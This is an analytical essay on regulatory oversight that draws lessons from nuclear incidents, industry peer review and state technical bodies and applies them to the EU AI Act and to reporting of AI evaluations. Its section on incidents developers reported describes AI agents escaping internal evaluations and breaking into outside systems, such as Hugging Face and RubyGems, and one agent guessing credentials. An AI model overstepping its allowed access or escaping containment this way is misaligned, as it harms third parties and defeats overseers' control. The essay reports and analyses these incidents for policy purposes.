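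The main question in these cases was whether somebody should have closed the plant or built defences, which are expensive to do based on one disputed model. Sending NISA the model would have cost almost nothing. An estimate can be too weak to justify closing a nuclear plant but strong enough that the regulator should see it.

### When a provisional result has to be reported

TEPCO's estimate stalled through a series of steps that each look fairly sensible. Engineers produce an alarming result, and a manager calls it provisional because the method is new or disputed. The company then asks experts to study it further, and until they reach a conclusion there is nothing final to report. The company decides what the experts study and can let the work run on. Meanwhile, the plant keeps operating on the old figure, which nobody has to justify again. Fukushima Daiichi operated this way for almost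 three years, protected against a tsunami of 5.7 metres.

The American rules would not necessarily have caught this. Operators must give the NRC information that is "complete and accurate in all material respects", which covers the Davis-Besse letters but applies only to what an operator submits or has to keep on file. A second part of the regulation requires an operator to report information with significant implications for public safety within two working days, but only if the operator has itself identified the information as significant. A company in TEPCO's position could say it was still assessing the information, and engineers who saw no "collective significance" in the rust would have had nothing to report.

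Davis-Besse produced another example in 2007. FirstEnergy had commissioned a new analysis for a dispute with its insurer, and the consultants concluded that the hole could have formed in as little as a few weeks, not years. According to the NRC, its inspectors heard about the analysis on 23 February, the day the insurer raised a safety concern about it. The NRC decided that the analysis contained nothing new and that current inspections would catch cracks in time. That may well be right, but the NRC could judge this only after seeing the analysis.

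A better rule would require an operator to report any calculation that, if correct, put the plant outside the conditions it was designed for, even if the operator doubted the result. It could attach its doubts, but it would have to send the figure within, say, 30 days. Under this rule, TEPCO's estimate would have reached NISA in the spring of 2008. The operator could still commission more research, but it would have to plan for the provisional figure if it had not persuaded the regulator otherwise by a set deadline. For inspections like those at Davis-Besse, the rule could require operators to list what they had been unable to see and to hand over the video.

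An AI developer's unpublished evaluations can stay provisional in a similar way. If a test of an unfinished model gives an alarming result, the developer can fairly say that the scaffold was experimental and that the model will change before release. It can then test the next version without ever finalizing the first result. A reporting rule based on results would need an equivalent of the plant's design limits, perhaps the danger thresholds that developers set in their own safety policies. The developer would report any result above a threshold, along with the model version and any reasons it has to doubt the result.

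Such a rule would have drawbacks. A nuclear operator already writes several thousand reports a year about conditions at its plant, and the inspectors at Davis-Besse could not follow up on everything they received. More reports could make the important ones harder to find, which is a reason to limit the rule to results that cross a design limit. Engineers might also avoid running calculations whose results they would have to report. Regulators could discourage this by punishing companies for withholding a result but never for obtaining one, and by requiring certain calculations.

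The rule would also need a regulator that wanted the findings. If TEPCO had sent NISA its estimate of a 15.7-metre tsunami in 2008, NISA might simply have agreed that the matter needed further study. But NISA would then have found it harder to say it had not known, especially if the rule also made the reports public.

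## Industry peer review and state technical bodies in nuclear safety

Nuclear regulators rely on outside expertise even when they employ many engineers. The companies that run US reactors inspect one another through the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which they founded in 1979, and share some of the results confidentially with the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. Other countries have relied on a technical support organisation, a state body that runs tests and analyses for the regulator but gives no orders to plants. France and Japan each had one and have since merged it into the regulator.

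### The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations

In March 1979 a relief valve stuck open at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania, the operators misread the situation, and part of the reactor core melted. Valves of that kind had failed eleven other times, but the industry had not shared the lessons. The presidential commission that investigated the accident told the industry to "set and police its own standards of excellence" as well as obey the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's rules. In December 1979 the utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO).

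*Hostages of Each Other* (Rees, 1994) gives the best-known explanation of why the utilities cooperated. An accident at the worst-run plant could have turned the public against all the others, so the well-run utilities had a strong interest in how the badly run ones behaved. Rees considers the result a surprising success for self-regulation.

The National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling examined the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in 2011 as a possible model for the oil industry. It found that INPO reviewed each of the country's 66 nuclear sites every two years. A team of about 20 people studied the plant's data for two weeks, then spent two weeks on site. A third were permanent inspectors, a third were on loan from utilities for 18 to 24 months, and the rest worked at other companies' plants and joined for that one review. INPO matched the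 industry's salaries, which government agencies usually cannot do.

Once a year, INPO's president met privately with the utilities' chief executives (26 at the time) and told them every site's grade, from 1 (the best) to 5. About 40% of sites got a 1, and 10% to 15% got a 3 or 4. An executive whose plant got a 4 had to explain it at the meeting. A 5 meant a shutdown, but INPO had not given one since the late 1980s.

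The grades also affected insurance prices. Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, a mutual insurer that covers damage to the plants themselves, charged well-rated sites less. It could look at the grades in INPO's office but not take copies. No utility had ever left INPO, and one that did would have had to show the insurer that it had equivalent oversight.

The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) earned much of its authority at Peach Bottom, a Pennsylvania nuclear plant where employees slept on the job. From December 1984, INPO reported pervasive safety problems there and pressed the owner with letters, meetings and further inspections. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission ordered the plant to shut down in March 1987. An INPO panel then criticised the owner's recovery plan so harshly that several top executives lost their jobs. But INPO had been complaining in private for more than two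 years before the shutdown, and people living nearby had no way of knowing what it had found.

### Whether the reviews made plants safer

The industry's operating and safety figures improved. According to World Nuclear News' *Nuclear the example for safety culture*, INPO's chief executive said that a typical reactor produced about 63% of its maximum output in the 1980s and about 91% decades later. Automatic shutdowns fell from around seven per reactor each year to typically none, and workers' routine radiation exposure fell to a sixth of its earlier level.

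It is hard to tell how much of this INPO caused. Every US utility with a nuclear plant joined, so there are no non-members for comparison, and the NRC tightened its own rules after the same accident. A 1998 MIT study attributed fewer unexpected shutdowns to INPO, but it used a model of the industry, so its result depends on assumptions about how utilities learn.

A change of ownership may explain some of the later gains. About half of US reactors passed from price-regulated utilities to independent power producers after states opened their electricity markets. Hausman (2014), in *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety*, compared these reactors before and after the sales with reactors that had not changed hands, and found that safety improved. But Lei and Tsai (2019), in *Market deregulation and nuclear safety*, corrected what they considered errors in the method and data of such research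 and found a much smaller and less significant effect. Researchers disagree about the sales even with a comparison group, so they are unlikely to settle how much INPO improved safety without one.

The reviews did not catch everything. INPO's teams must have visited Davis-Besse about three times while boric acid was collecting on its reactor head. The Union of Concerned Scientists, a campaign group, has accused both INPO and the NRC of inspecting some plants with too little scepticism, and has asked whether an industry-funded body can be impartial.

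### What the NRC may read

The NRC and INPO have a written agreement on what information they share, and renewed it in NRC's *Memorandum of Agreement* (2007). GAO's *NRC's Relationship With the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations* (1991) describes how an earlier version worked. The NRC's inspectors at each plant had to read INPO's report on that plant and record that they had done so. They also checked that the utility had reported any significant safety problem to the NRC through the official route. But they could not keep INPO's report, copy it for colleagues or use it as a basis for regulatory action.

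The secrecy mainly covered INPO's opinions, because the utility still had to report serious problems and the public could read those reports. An inspector who read INPO's evaluation could also notice problems that the utility had not reported. But NRC staff could not give GAO any example of following up a safety concern after reading an INPO evaluation. They said this was because the findings were very general and inspectors already knew about the significant problems.

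INPO's work reduced what the NRC told the public. The NRC was issuing about 90 notices a year to warn plants of possible safety problems. Over two years, it decided not to issue about 12 others, including one about badly adjusted relief valves at three plants, because INPO had already warned the industry. The plants still got the warnings, but INPO's notices, unlike the NRC's, were not public. GAO recommended that the NRC issue its own notices even when INPO had already sent a warning.

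The NRC also inspected less. In 1981 its special teams carried out ten inspections of how well managers controlled their plants. In 1982 the NRC cut these to between three and six a year because INPO was doing similar reviews, which NRC staff considered more thorough. It later abandoned the inspections because a team that visited Davis-Besse in 1984 had not detected the potential for the extensive equipment failures that soon followed in the plant's cooling system. After that, the NRC preferred inspections that started with the hardware and turned to management only if the hardware had a problem.

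The NRC is now planning further cuts. Its chair, Ho Nieh, told Camacho (2026), in *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman*, that INPO's process is "way more intrusive than anything the NRC does". Nieh has defended a plan to reduce inspections by pointing to the industry's robust safety culture. That may be a fair description, but the public can't read the reviews that would support it. The NRC and INPO also worked together on the NRC's *Tenth National Report for the Convention on Nuclear Safety* (2026), the US government's account of its nuclear safety to other countries.

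Some new reactor companies are staying out of INPO, which cannot make them join. Camacho found that only one of nine companies in a government pilot programme for advanced reactors belonged to INPO's programme for reactor suppliers, although another hoped to join. An adviser to one start-up said it was too early to commit before the NRC had decided how to oversee small reactors. If the NRC inspects less because it trusts INPO, a company outside INPO could get less scrutiny from both.

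### Candour in return for secrecy

INPO argues that confidentiality lets people speak more freely. Its officials told GAO that publication would make utilities defensive, and that they would then aim to meet the legal minimum and avoid criticism. Environmental Law Reporter's *Critical Mass Energy Project v. NRC* (1992) notes that INPO's reports draw on frank comments by plant employees.

That case began in 1984, when a campaign group asked the NRC for INPO's reports under the Freedom of Information Act, which gives the public a right to see federal records. The NRC refused under the Act's Exemption 4, which protects confidential commercial information. It argued that the reports were a unique source of information and that publishing them would make it harder to get more.

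Under a test that courts had used since 1974, the government could withhold information only by showing that disclosure would impair its ability to obtain information or cause the supplier substantial competitive harm. A trial judge twice accepted the NRC's case, but each time appeal judges found the evidence insufficient. The full appeals court then took up the case and changed the test, according to the Department of Justice's *New Leading Case Under Exemption 4* (1992). The court ruled, by seven votes to four, that an agency could withhold information a company had given voluntarily if the company would not customarily make it public.

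The NRC won without proving to the appeal judges that publication would make INPO's reports less candid. The claim is plausible, since an engineer may well hesitate to criticise a manager in a public document. But the new rule gave nearly automatic protection to information a company volunteered, while keeping the older test for information it had to supply. This gave the NRC a reason not to order plants to supply the information in INPO's reports, though it could have done so for much of it.

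The Supreme Court removed that difference in 2019 in *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media*, a case about a newspaper's request for the amounts that individual shops had received through the food stamp programme. The court held, by six votes to three, that information is confidential at least when its owner keeps it private and the government has given an assurance of privacy (SCOTUSblog, *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media*, 2019). Nobody has to show competitive harm any longer. The Department of Justice's *Exemption 4 after the Supreme Court's Ruling* explains that the justices saw no good reason to give "confidential" one meaning for voluntary information and another for compulsory information. They left open whether the government's assurance is essential, and several lower courts have since decided that it isn't, according to the law-firm blog *Freedom of Information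 Act (FOIA)*.

A US agency that wants test results from an AI developer can promise to keep them secret even if it compels the developer to hand them over, so it no longer has to rely on voluntary disclosure to offer that protection. But a developer that keeps its safety tests private can probably keep them out of public view after the government has them. Outside researchers would then be unable to check whether the agency had understood the results.

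### State experts in France and Japan

France's Institute for Radiological Protection and Nuclear Safety (IRSN) began work in 2002 and had more than three times as many staff as the nuclear regulator, ASN. When an operator wanted to change a safety system or keep an old reactor running, ASN could send the file to IRSN, which analysed it and gave an opinion before ASN made the decision. IRSN published its opinions, so outsiders could see when ASN had not followed them.

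In February 2023 the French government proposed merging ASN, the nuclear safety regulator, with IRSN, the institute that gave it technical advice. The government was planning new reactors and wanted faster decisions. It also argued that a single body would make better use of scarce specialists. IRSN's staff unions and other opponents feared that experts who worked under the decision-makers would feel pressure to give convenient advice, and they thought it was a bad time to reorganise. Parliament rejected the merger that spring but approved it in 2024, and the combined authority, ASNR, started work on 1 January 2025. The law requires ASNR to keep expert assessment distinct from decision-making, but leaves much of the detail to its internal rules.

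Japan merged its technical support body into its nuclear regulator because the regulator had been too weak. The Japan Nuclear Energy Safety Organization (JNES), founded in 2003, carried out inspections and safety analysis for the Nuclear and Industrial Safety Agency (NISA), whose own officials often rotated through other jobs in the economy ministry. After the Fukushima accident, parliament wanted a regulator with technical staff of its own, and JNES became part of NISA's replacement, the Nuclear Regulation Authority, in March 2014.

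Before the Fukushima accident, Japan's nuclear regulator, NISA, had a separate expert body, JNES, but it was not much help. JNES took part in the 2006 study group that alerted NISA and the plant's operator, TEPCO, to the danger of flooding, but NISA still did not require TEPCO to protect the plant.

Davis-Besse gives some support to both sides of the argument about separating technical bodies from regulators. The NRC's inspectors and specialists did not share the signs of leakage even though they worked for the same agency, so a merger doesn't guarantee that staff will share findings. But the staff voted on the delay at an unrecorded meeting, whereas a separate body with a duty to publish its opinion would have had to state in writing whether the plant was safe.

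Most of the benefit of keeping the technical body separate from the regulator seems to come from the technical body's written opinion. A merged authority could keep that benefit by publishing its experts' assessment, under their names, before it announces a decision. It would lose the benefit if it published only a single agreed text after the decision.

### The Frontier Model Forum as an AI version of INPO

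Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum in July 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined the following year. Its members work on common safety practices, and in 2025 they agreed to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities in their models. This sharing resembles INPO's private warnings about faulty valves. The Forum did not set out to inspect or grade its members. As of 2025, developers had come closest to peer review outside the Forum, when OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models and published the results that August.

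AI developers have some of the same reasons to cooperate that the utilities had, because a disaster caused by one company's model could lead to harsh rules for all of them. But in 1979 most US utilities had a local monopoly, so they lost no customers by helping a badly run plant in another state. AI developers compete for the same customers and staff, and an inspector on loan from a rival would learn valuable secrets.

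The oil spill commission saw similar obstacles to copying INPO in offshore drilling. Nuclear plants stay in one place and use a few known designs, while drilling companies keep changing their technology and guard it from one another. Oil executives also worried that cooperating on safety could expose them to antitrust claims. The commission still recommended an industry safety institute, on condition that it stay separate from the American Petroleum Institute, the industry's lobby group. The industry set up its Center for Offshore Safety inside the American Petroleum Institute the same year.

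The commission also insisted that self-policing could only supplement a strong regulator. It cited as a warning a voluntary programme, begun in 2004, under which the Securities and Exchange Commission let large investment banks assess their own risks. The agency's chairman ended it in 2008 and called it "fundamentally flawed". The NRC backed INPO at Peach Bottom, and the utilities' insurer could make leaving INPO very expensive. The Forum has no comparable regulator or insurer, so its members could probably ignore any bad review it gave them.

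### State testing institutes as technical support organisations

AISI and CAISI, which leave decisions to others, look more like IRSN before the merger. *Public vs Private Bodies* (Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, 2024) offers some support for giving such institutes a large role. It compares nine audit regimes, mostly American, in fields including aviation, accounting, medical software and nuclear cybersecurity. Public bodies did more of the auditing themselves where the possible harm to outsiders was greater and less certain, the information was more sensitive, and firms' claims were more expensive to verify. They also did more in industries with only a few large firms.

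Stein and colleagues therefore recommend that public bodies participate directly in the most critical tests of AI models, especially those that need access to a model's internal workings. Private auditors under public supervision could handle company governance, most security audits and standard benchmarks that need only ordinary access. The NRC's experience at Davis-Besse, where a review of management missed equipment problems, is a reason to keep the two kinds of work connected.

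The study shows who does the auditing in each industry, but it did not measure whether the audits work. Its scores are also rough. They range from 1 to 3 and combine these factors with others, such as public attention. Nuclear cybersecurity scored highest at 2.66, and accounting was among the lowest at 1.43. Stein and colleagues scored advanced AI anywhere from 1.7 to 2.86, depending on how dangerous it turns out to be and how the industry develops. A reader who thinks the risks are modest could use the same method to argue for mostly private auditing.

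Stein and colleagues' estimate that a country like the United States needs hundreds of public AI auditors is similarly uncertain, and they call their figures initial approximations. They scaled each regulator's staff to an AI industry worth $25 billion. This gave 1,250 to 2,000 people based on the 40 who work in nuclear cybersecurity, but only 100 to 200 based on the 1,200 who work in medical devices.

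IRSN's relationship with its regulator mattered more than its size, and the AI institutes have no similar relationship. A French operator had to submit its safety case to the regulator, which could pass it to IRSN. AISI depends on developers' cooperation, and Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 without giving it early access. CAISI works through voluntary agreements. IRSN also answered questions from a regulator that had the power to act on its findings. A bank supervisor may read an AISI report, but AISI did not necessarily write it to answer the supervisor's question.

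Banking, medical and nuclear regulators may all need advice on the same AI model, so a shared testing institute makes more sense than one merged with a single regulator, as France and Japan did with their nuclear institutes. An institute inside one regulator would be less useful to the others. The shared institute would need a formal way to take questions. The FDA, for instance, could ask whether an update had changed how often a model misses signs of an emergency. The institute would reply in writing, naming the version it tested and the test conditions, and publish as much of the answer as it safely could. To do that reliably, it would need a legal right to test the model.

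## The European Union's route from model developer to sector authority

Unlike AISI, the European Commission has a legal right to test AI models. Under the EU's AI Act, the Commission's AI Office can demand documents from the developers of general-purpose models and run its own tests. National regulators, which the Act calls market surveillance authorities, supervise the products that companies build on those models. A national regulator that can't get the information it needs about a model can ask the AI Office for it. A 2026 law, the Digital Omnibus, amended this arrangement.

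### What developers have to write down

*Article 53*, in the European Commission's online edition of the amended Act, requires developers to keep a technical file on each general-purpose model. The file covers how the developer trained and tested the model and includes the evaluation results. The AI Office and national authorities can see it only if they ask.

Developers must also write a guide for companies that want to build on the model. The guide must give them "a good understanding of the capabilities and limitations" of the model, but the developer may protect its trade secrets. Article 53 mentions evaluation results only for the file for authorities. A software company could therefore learn from the guide that a model handles some languages badly without seeing the tests that showed it.

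Article 55 places extra duties on developers of the most capable models, which the Act calls models with systemic risk. These developers must assess and reduce large-scale risks and report serious incidents. Most have signed the EU's Code of Practice, a voluntary document that describes one way to comply. Before releasing such a model in the EU, a signatory normally sends the AI Office a Safety and Security Model Report. The report covers the model, its safeguards, the developer's risk tests and the developer's reasons for considering the remaining risk acceptable.

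The model report has an advantage over the technical file because the AI Office gets it without having to ask, but the developer writes both. The Code also concentrates on dangers such as biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control over a model, so a model report may contain little that helps a regulator of banks or lifts. Signatories send the report to the AI Office, not to those regulators.

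### A financial supervisor and a credit-scoring system

Suppose a European bank rates loan applicants with software that a local supplier built on a US developer's language model. The national financial supervisor tests the software on 1,000 pairs of invented applications, each pair identical except for the applicant's name. The software approves 64% of the applicants whose names are common in a particular region and 71% of the others. A gap that large is very unlikely to be chance. A&O Shearman's *The European Commission publishes draft guidance for serious AI incidents* describes a similar example of a serious incident from the Commission's draft guidance, in which credit scoring excludes people with names from certain regions.

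The AI Act classes the credit scoring of individuals as high-risk. Under Article 74, the authority that supervises a bank's financial services normally also enforces the Act's rules on the high-risk systems the bank uses for those services. It can demand full access to the supplier's documentation and to the data used to develop and test the software. It can also get the source code if it needs the code to judge whether the system complies and has exhausted its other checks or found them insufficient. The Omnibus postponed the duties for credit-scoring systems until December 2027, so the authority could not enforce them before then.

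At this stage the supplier has test results for the finished software, and the developer has those for the model. The supplier must show the supervisor everything it has, but it can't pass on results the developer never gave it.

The supervisor might not need the developer's results, because it has already shown that the software treats applicants unfairly, and it can order corrections without knowing the cause. The same argument supports testing a finished medical device. But if the unfairness comes from the model and not from the supplier's instructions, other banks' software may have the same fault. The supervisor would also want to know whether a newer version of the model would fix the fault or make it worse.

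Article 53 entitles national supervisors to request the technical file from the developer and obliges the developer to cooperate. However, the AI Office enforces the rules on general-purpose models, as the European Commission's *Market Surveillance Authorities under the AI Act* explains. If the developer refuses, the supervisor will need the AI Office's help.

### The 30-day request

Under the European Commission's *Article 75*, if the supervisor has made "all appropriate efforts" and still cannot finish its investigation, it may then send the AI Office a reasoned request, and the AI Office must enforce access to the information. The AI Office must also supply, without delay and within 30 days, what it "considers to be relevant" to whether the system complies. The 2024 Act contained both the deadline and this discretion, and the Omnibus did not change them.

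The AI Office's discretion protects developers from a financial supervisor that asks for an entire safety file to settle a question about loans, but it also lets the Office decide which results the supervisor sees. A specialist in language models might send the developer's fairness tests and leave out a test of how well the model reads foreign addresses, even though misread addresses could be the cause of the gap. The supervisor would have no way to notice the omission. It could reduce this risk by first asking for a list of every test the developer ran, with the model version and date, and then requesting particular results.

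Thirty days should be enough if the AI Office already has the technical file. Otherwise, it has to get the information from the developer. Article 91 lets the European Commission demand the file and any further information it needs to assess "compliance of the provider", which here means the developer. But the supervisor is investigating another company's product, so the developer could object that a question about loan applicants falls outside Article 91. If that objection succeeded, Article 75 would be of little use to national authorities.

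Getting the AI Office to run a new test would be harder still. Under *Article 92* of the EU AI Act, it may evaluate a model to check the developer's compliance if the documents are insufficient, or to investigate systemic risks across the EU. It must first consult the AI Board, on which the member states sit. Unfairness in one bank's software would probably not qualify as a systemic risk. If nobody has tested the model for this fault, the supervisor may have to test it through the supplier's access, without the logs or older versions that the developer could provide.

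The Act's confidentiality rules cover everything the supervisor receives. In the 2024 text, these rules protect trade secrets and source code but still let authorities exchange information and issue warnings. The supervisor could use a confidential test result in its investigation, but it generally couldn't publish the result or show it to the bank if that would reveal a trade secret. The supervisor might therefore have to order the bank to stop using the software without showing the bank the best evidence. The FDA's proposed master files would have the same problem.

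The supervisor can share its findings with other supervisors. Under Article 74, national bank supervisors in the euro area's joint supervision system should report to the ECB, without delay, anything that may matter for its oversight of banks' financial soundness. The ECB would then be the fourth organisation to handle the finding, after the developer, the AI Office and the national supervisor, or the fifth if the supplier had also handled it.

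None of this would have helped much with Claude Mythos. Article 75 lets an authority request information about a model when investigating a high-risk system, but a bank supervisor that wants to know whether criminals could use a model against a bank has no such system to investigate.

### What the Omnibus changed

The main change is that the AI Office now has sole authority over most products whose developer also developed the underlying model. Exceptions include systems provided by financial institutions. In the example, the supplier and the model developer are separate companies, so the financial supervisor keeps the case. If the US developer had sold the bank a complete credit-scoring system of its own, the AI Office would supervise the developer, while the financial supervisor would apparently still oversee how the bank used the system.

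A financial supervisor that suspected a model developer of breaking the law could ask the AI Office to investigate. The AI Office would have up to four months to say whether it intended to act. If it did act, it would report major developments without disclosing confidential information. By comparison, the supervisor might wait 30 days for evidence about a model inside another company's product.

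The AI Office has stronger powers over these products than over the models themselves. Under *Article 75a* (artificialintelligenceact.eu), it can enter a company's premises in the EU, copy its records, question staff and order the company to explain its system. Articles 91 and 92 give it no similar right to inspect a developer's offices to examine a model. The new inspection right may be less useful against a US developer whose test logs and engineers are in California.

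The AI Office can appoint outside experts to help it monitor these products, and it must share the information they obtain with the relevant national authorities. But anyone who receives information collected under Article 75a may use it only for the purposes of the AI Act. If the AI Office found that a bank's credit-scoring system badly underestimated the risk of default, the bank's supervisor might not be allowed to use that finding to make the bank hold more capital. The supervisor could still test the system itself under banking law.

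The AI Office receives reports of serious incidents involving high-risk products under its sole authority, and passes the relevant information to the authority in the country where the provider or its legal representative is based. If a US developer had its representative in Ireland and the harmed borrowers lived in Austria, the information would go to the Irish authority. The Austrian authority would depend on the AI Office or the Irish authority to pass it on.

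That requires authorities to know whom to contact. An April 2026 version of the Commission's list of national contact points included one for only 8 of the 27 member states, and three of those still awaited final adoption. The list may be much fuller now, and a country with a blank entry could still have had an authority. But it would have had trouble sending the AI Office a request to investigate, because the amended Act routes such requests through the contact point.

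### The incidents that developers reported

The AI Office's first serious test was a series of accidents during developers' own evaluations. On 16 July 2026 Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets, disclosed that an autonomous AI agent had broken into its systems. Five days later, according to *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026), OpenAI said that the agents involved were its own. They ran on GPT-5.6 Sol and a more powerful unreleased model, and had escaped during an internal evaluation. Anthropic disclosed that Claude had gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations during testing. In September, according to *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026), Google reported that a Gemini model had entered the systems of three real companies. The model had guessed credentials that it treated as part of the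 exercise.

The Act requires developers of models with systemic risk to report serious incidents to the AI Office "without undue delay". They must also tell national authorities "as appropriate", according to the text quoted in act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*. A financial supervisor is therefore not guaranteed to hear about a hacking incident, even one relevant to every bank in its country.

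OpenAI reported the Hugging Face attack to the AI Office but filed no formal report on an earlier one, as Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* revealed in September. In May, OpenAI's agents had targeted RubyGems, an online software registry. Independent security researchers disclosed this and alleged that the agents had tried to exploit a recently discovered flaw. OpenAI said it could not confirm the allegation and that the agents had used the registry for harmless tasks and to retrieve public information. OpenAI had also not reported an incident in which its agents used a German-language website as a makeshift discussion forum.

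Soares says the Act required a report on RubyGems. That may be right, but Euractiv notes that the Act does not make clear how serious an incident has to be before it must be reported, and suggests that OpenAI may be reading the duty narrowly. The US rule on nuclear safety information has the same weakness, since each company judges for itself which information is significant enough to report. An agent that only downloads public files may not warrant a report, but in this case the developer and the researchers disagreed about what the agents had tried to do, and the AI Office could have judged better with a formal report and the logs.

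### Critics of the reporting rules

Arnold and Llerena argued in July that the Hugging Face incident showed the need for better information-sharing requirements. In *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, the legal scholars Bastians and Herbosch (2026) agree that the Act covered this incident but warn that it may not cover future ones. Fischer and Presta (2026) wrote in *AI Goes Off Script* at the end of November that companies were still deciding how, when and what to report.

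The Commission responds that the rules are adequate and that developers need to follow them. In September it urged them to take incident reporting seriously. Its reporting template states that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing, which removes one reason not to report. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that the AI Office has also opened a complaint tool, a whistleblower tool and a channel for companies that build on other companies' models. These channels could matter more than a stricter definition of "serious", because they give the AI Office sources that the developer does not control. In the credit-scoring example, the software supplier could report a fault in the model without waiting for the developer to admit it.

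Critics have no proven alternative. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) found that earlier proposals made different and even conflicting design choices, and that nobody had comprehensively analysed which designs suit which circumstances. As of July 2025, only the EU and China had made incident reporting for general-purpose AI compulsory, so there was little experience to learn from.

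A stricter duty to report to the AI Office would also not settle who should be told next. The Hugging Face report reached the AI Office, but the Act doesn't specify which national authorities should then have received it. A bank supervisor would want to know how the agents got in and whether banks use the same software. The AI Office could send this information in a short technical notice, with the developer's trade secrets removed.

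### The questions to OpenAI and Anthropic

The AI Office gained its enforcement powers over general-purpose models on 2 August 2026. It can now restrict or recall a model and fine its developer up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). The European Commission had said beforehand that it would continue to rely first on "technical compliance dialogues" with developers and use formal powers where these were not sufficient.

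The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. They went to dozens of companies, according to Boursorama's *IA : après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations* (2026), and developers of models with systemic risk got additional questions about their duties under Article 55. Mätzler, whose firm represents model developers in the EU, saw this as a change from the very cooperative supervision of the previous year. In October, Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, said the questions covered security, outside evaluation, and how developers monitor the use of their models. The security questions included whether developers run their models in environments the models can't break out of.

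OpenAI and Anthropic had already handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office judged them insufficient and sent formal requests, according to a Euronews report cited in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026). It asked for more detail on the breaches and whether they had affected any organisation based in the EU. The AI Office evidently thought voluntary disclosure had left some basic questions open. A testing institute without legal powers would have had to keep relying on voluntary disclosure.

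Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of both companies, which could open that month or in January. A Commission spokesperson would confirm only that it was "currently assessing the replies" (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). By then, more than seven weeks had passed since the first news of the requests. These cases are complicated and could lead to large fines, so they are a poor guide to how long a routine question would take. But if the AI Office had to obtain new information from a reluctant developer for a financial supervisor, 30 days would be very tight.

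Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, a group that campaigns on AI risks, called the first requests necessary but not enough to enforce the Act. Harshvardhan Pandit of Trinity College Dublin pointed out that a developer threatened with a ban on one model can say it has fixed the problem or moved to another model. He wants regulators to clarify which safeguards they could require, perhaps including limits on internet access until a developer has dealt with a safety problem.

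### Whether the Act covers internal tests

OpenAI's and Anthropic's best legal defence may be that the incidents happened during testing. The Act does not apply to research, testing or development before a model goes on the market. Constantin reports that several lawyers therefore doubt that the AI Office can act on these incidents. Gianmarco Gori of the Vrije Universiteit Brussel told Soares that the Act is product legislation, centred on when a company puts something on the market. He also said that experts have not settled what the AI Office can do about a model before its release.

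The Commission takes a broader view. It told Soares that developers must assess and reduce systemic risks from the start of a model's large pre-training run, the first and longest stage of training, until the model is retired. People familiar with the planned investigations told Bloomberg that the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. On this argument, the AI Office would be punishing the developer for poor preparation before a test.

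The exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions, and a court could reasonably decide either way on whether OpenAI's test falls into this category. Hugging Face's servers were real, but the Act defines real-world testing in terms of planned trials outside a laboratory, and OpenAI had meant its agents to stay inside the test environment. If GPT-5.6 Sol was already on the market at the time of the test, an exemption for work before release would be harder to apply to it than to the unreleased model.

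Under a narrow reading of the Act, the AI Office could not investigate some of the most informative failures until after the model's release, and might never be able to if the developer did not release it. The office would probably still see some of the results in the model report, but the developer would have chosen what to include. A broad reading might discourage developers from running dangerous tests or from writing down what happened. Regulators could limit this, as with the nuclear rule proposed earlier, by punishing poor containment and concealment but never a bad result in itself.

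If the Act doesn't apply, it is unclear who would be responsible for the damage. Gori noted that under the EU's product liability rules, a manufacturer can argue that it lost control of a product against its will. He questioned whether that defence should be enough for an AI developer, or whether regulators should look at what the company did to prevent the escape.

### Staff and outside testers

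Before the new powers took effect, Virkkunen said in a parliamentary answer that the AI Office had more than 140 staff, including over 40 in its AI safety unit, according to Pisonero Hernández in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*. Most of the safety staff had technical backgrounds, particularly in cybersecurity. Stein and colleagues' rough estimates of how many public auditors a country like the United States would need started at 100, and the AI Office deals with developers from all over the world. However, it does not have to test every model itself.

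The European Commission can hire outside experts to help test models. In 2025 it invited bids for about €9 million of technical assistance, covering tests for risks such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and loss of control. It can also appoint independent experts to evaluate a model under Article 92 of the AI Act. Some may come from its Scientific Panel, a group of 60 experts whose remit, according to Agence Europe's *European Commission sets up independent experts to support application of EU rules*, includes assessment methods and cross-border market surveillance. The Commission's AI Office has also appointed a lead scientific adviser to support model testing.

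Brando Benifei, who helped to negotiate the Act for the European Parliament, thinks the AI Office has the powers it needs but lacks political backing, money and expertise. More staff would help with OpenAI and Anthropic, but a financial supervisor with a question about loan applicants needs somebody at the AI Office who understands both credit and language models. Specialists in cyberattacks may not be the right people to decide which test results are relevant. National supervisors could lend the AI Office staff. Article 75a already allows this, with the national authority's agreement, for products under the AI Office's sole authority, and a similar arrangement would be useful for the 30-day requests.

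## Outside reviewers of frontier developers in the United States

No American authority has the AI Office's powers over model developers. Federal testers examine models under voluntary agreements, California and New York have passed reporting laws, and developers invite private reviewers and help set the terms of their reviews. METR's work on Anthropic in 2026 is the most informative case so far, because METR read both the public and private versions of an Anthropic risk report.

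### Just under a factor of two

AI developers use their models for part of the research behind the next ones. If this speeds up progress enough, new capabilities could arrive faster than anyone can test them or write rules for them. Anthropic's safety policy therefore sets an early warning threshold at a doubling of the pace of progress. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026) covered the August risk report in which Anthropic judged that it had not reached that threshold.

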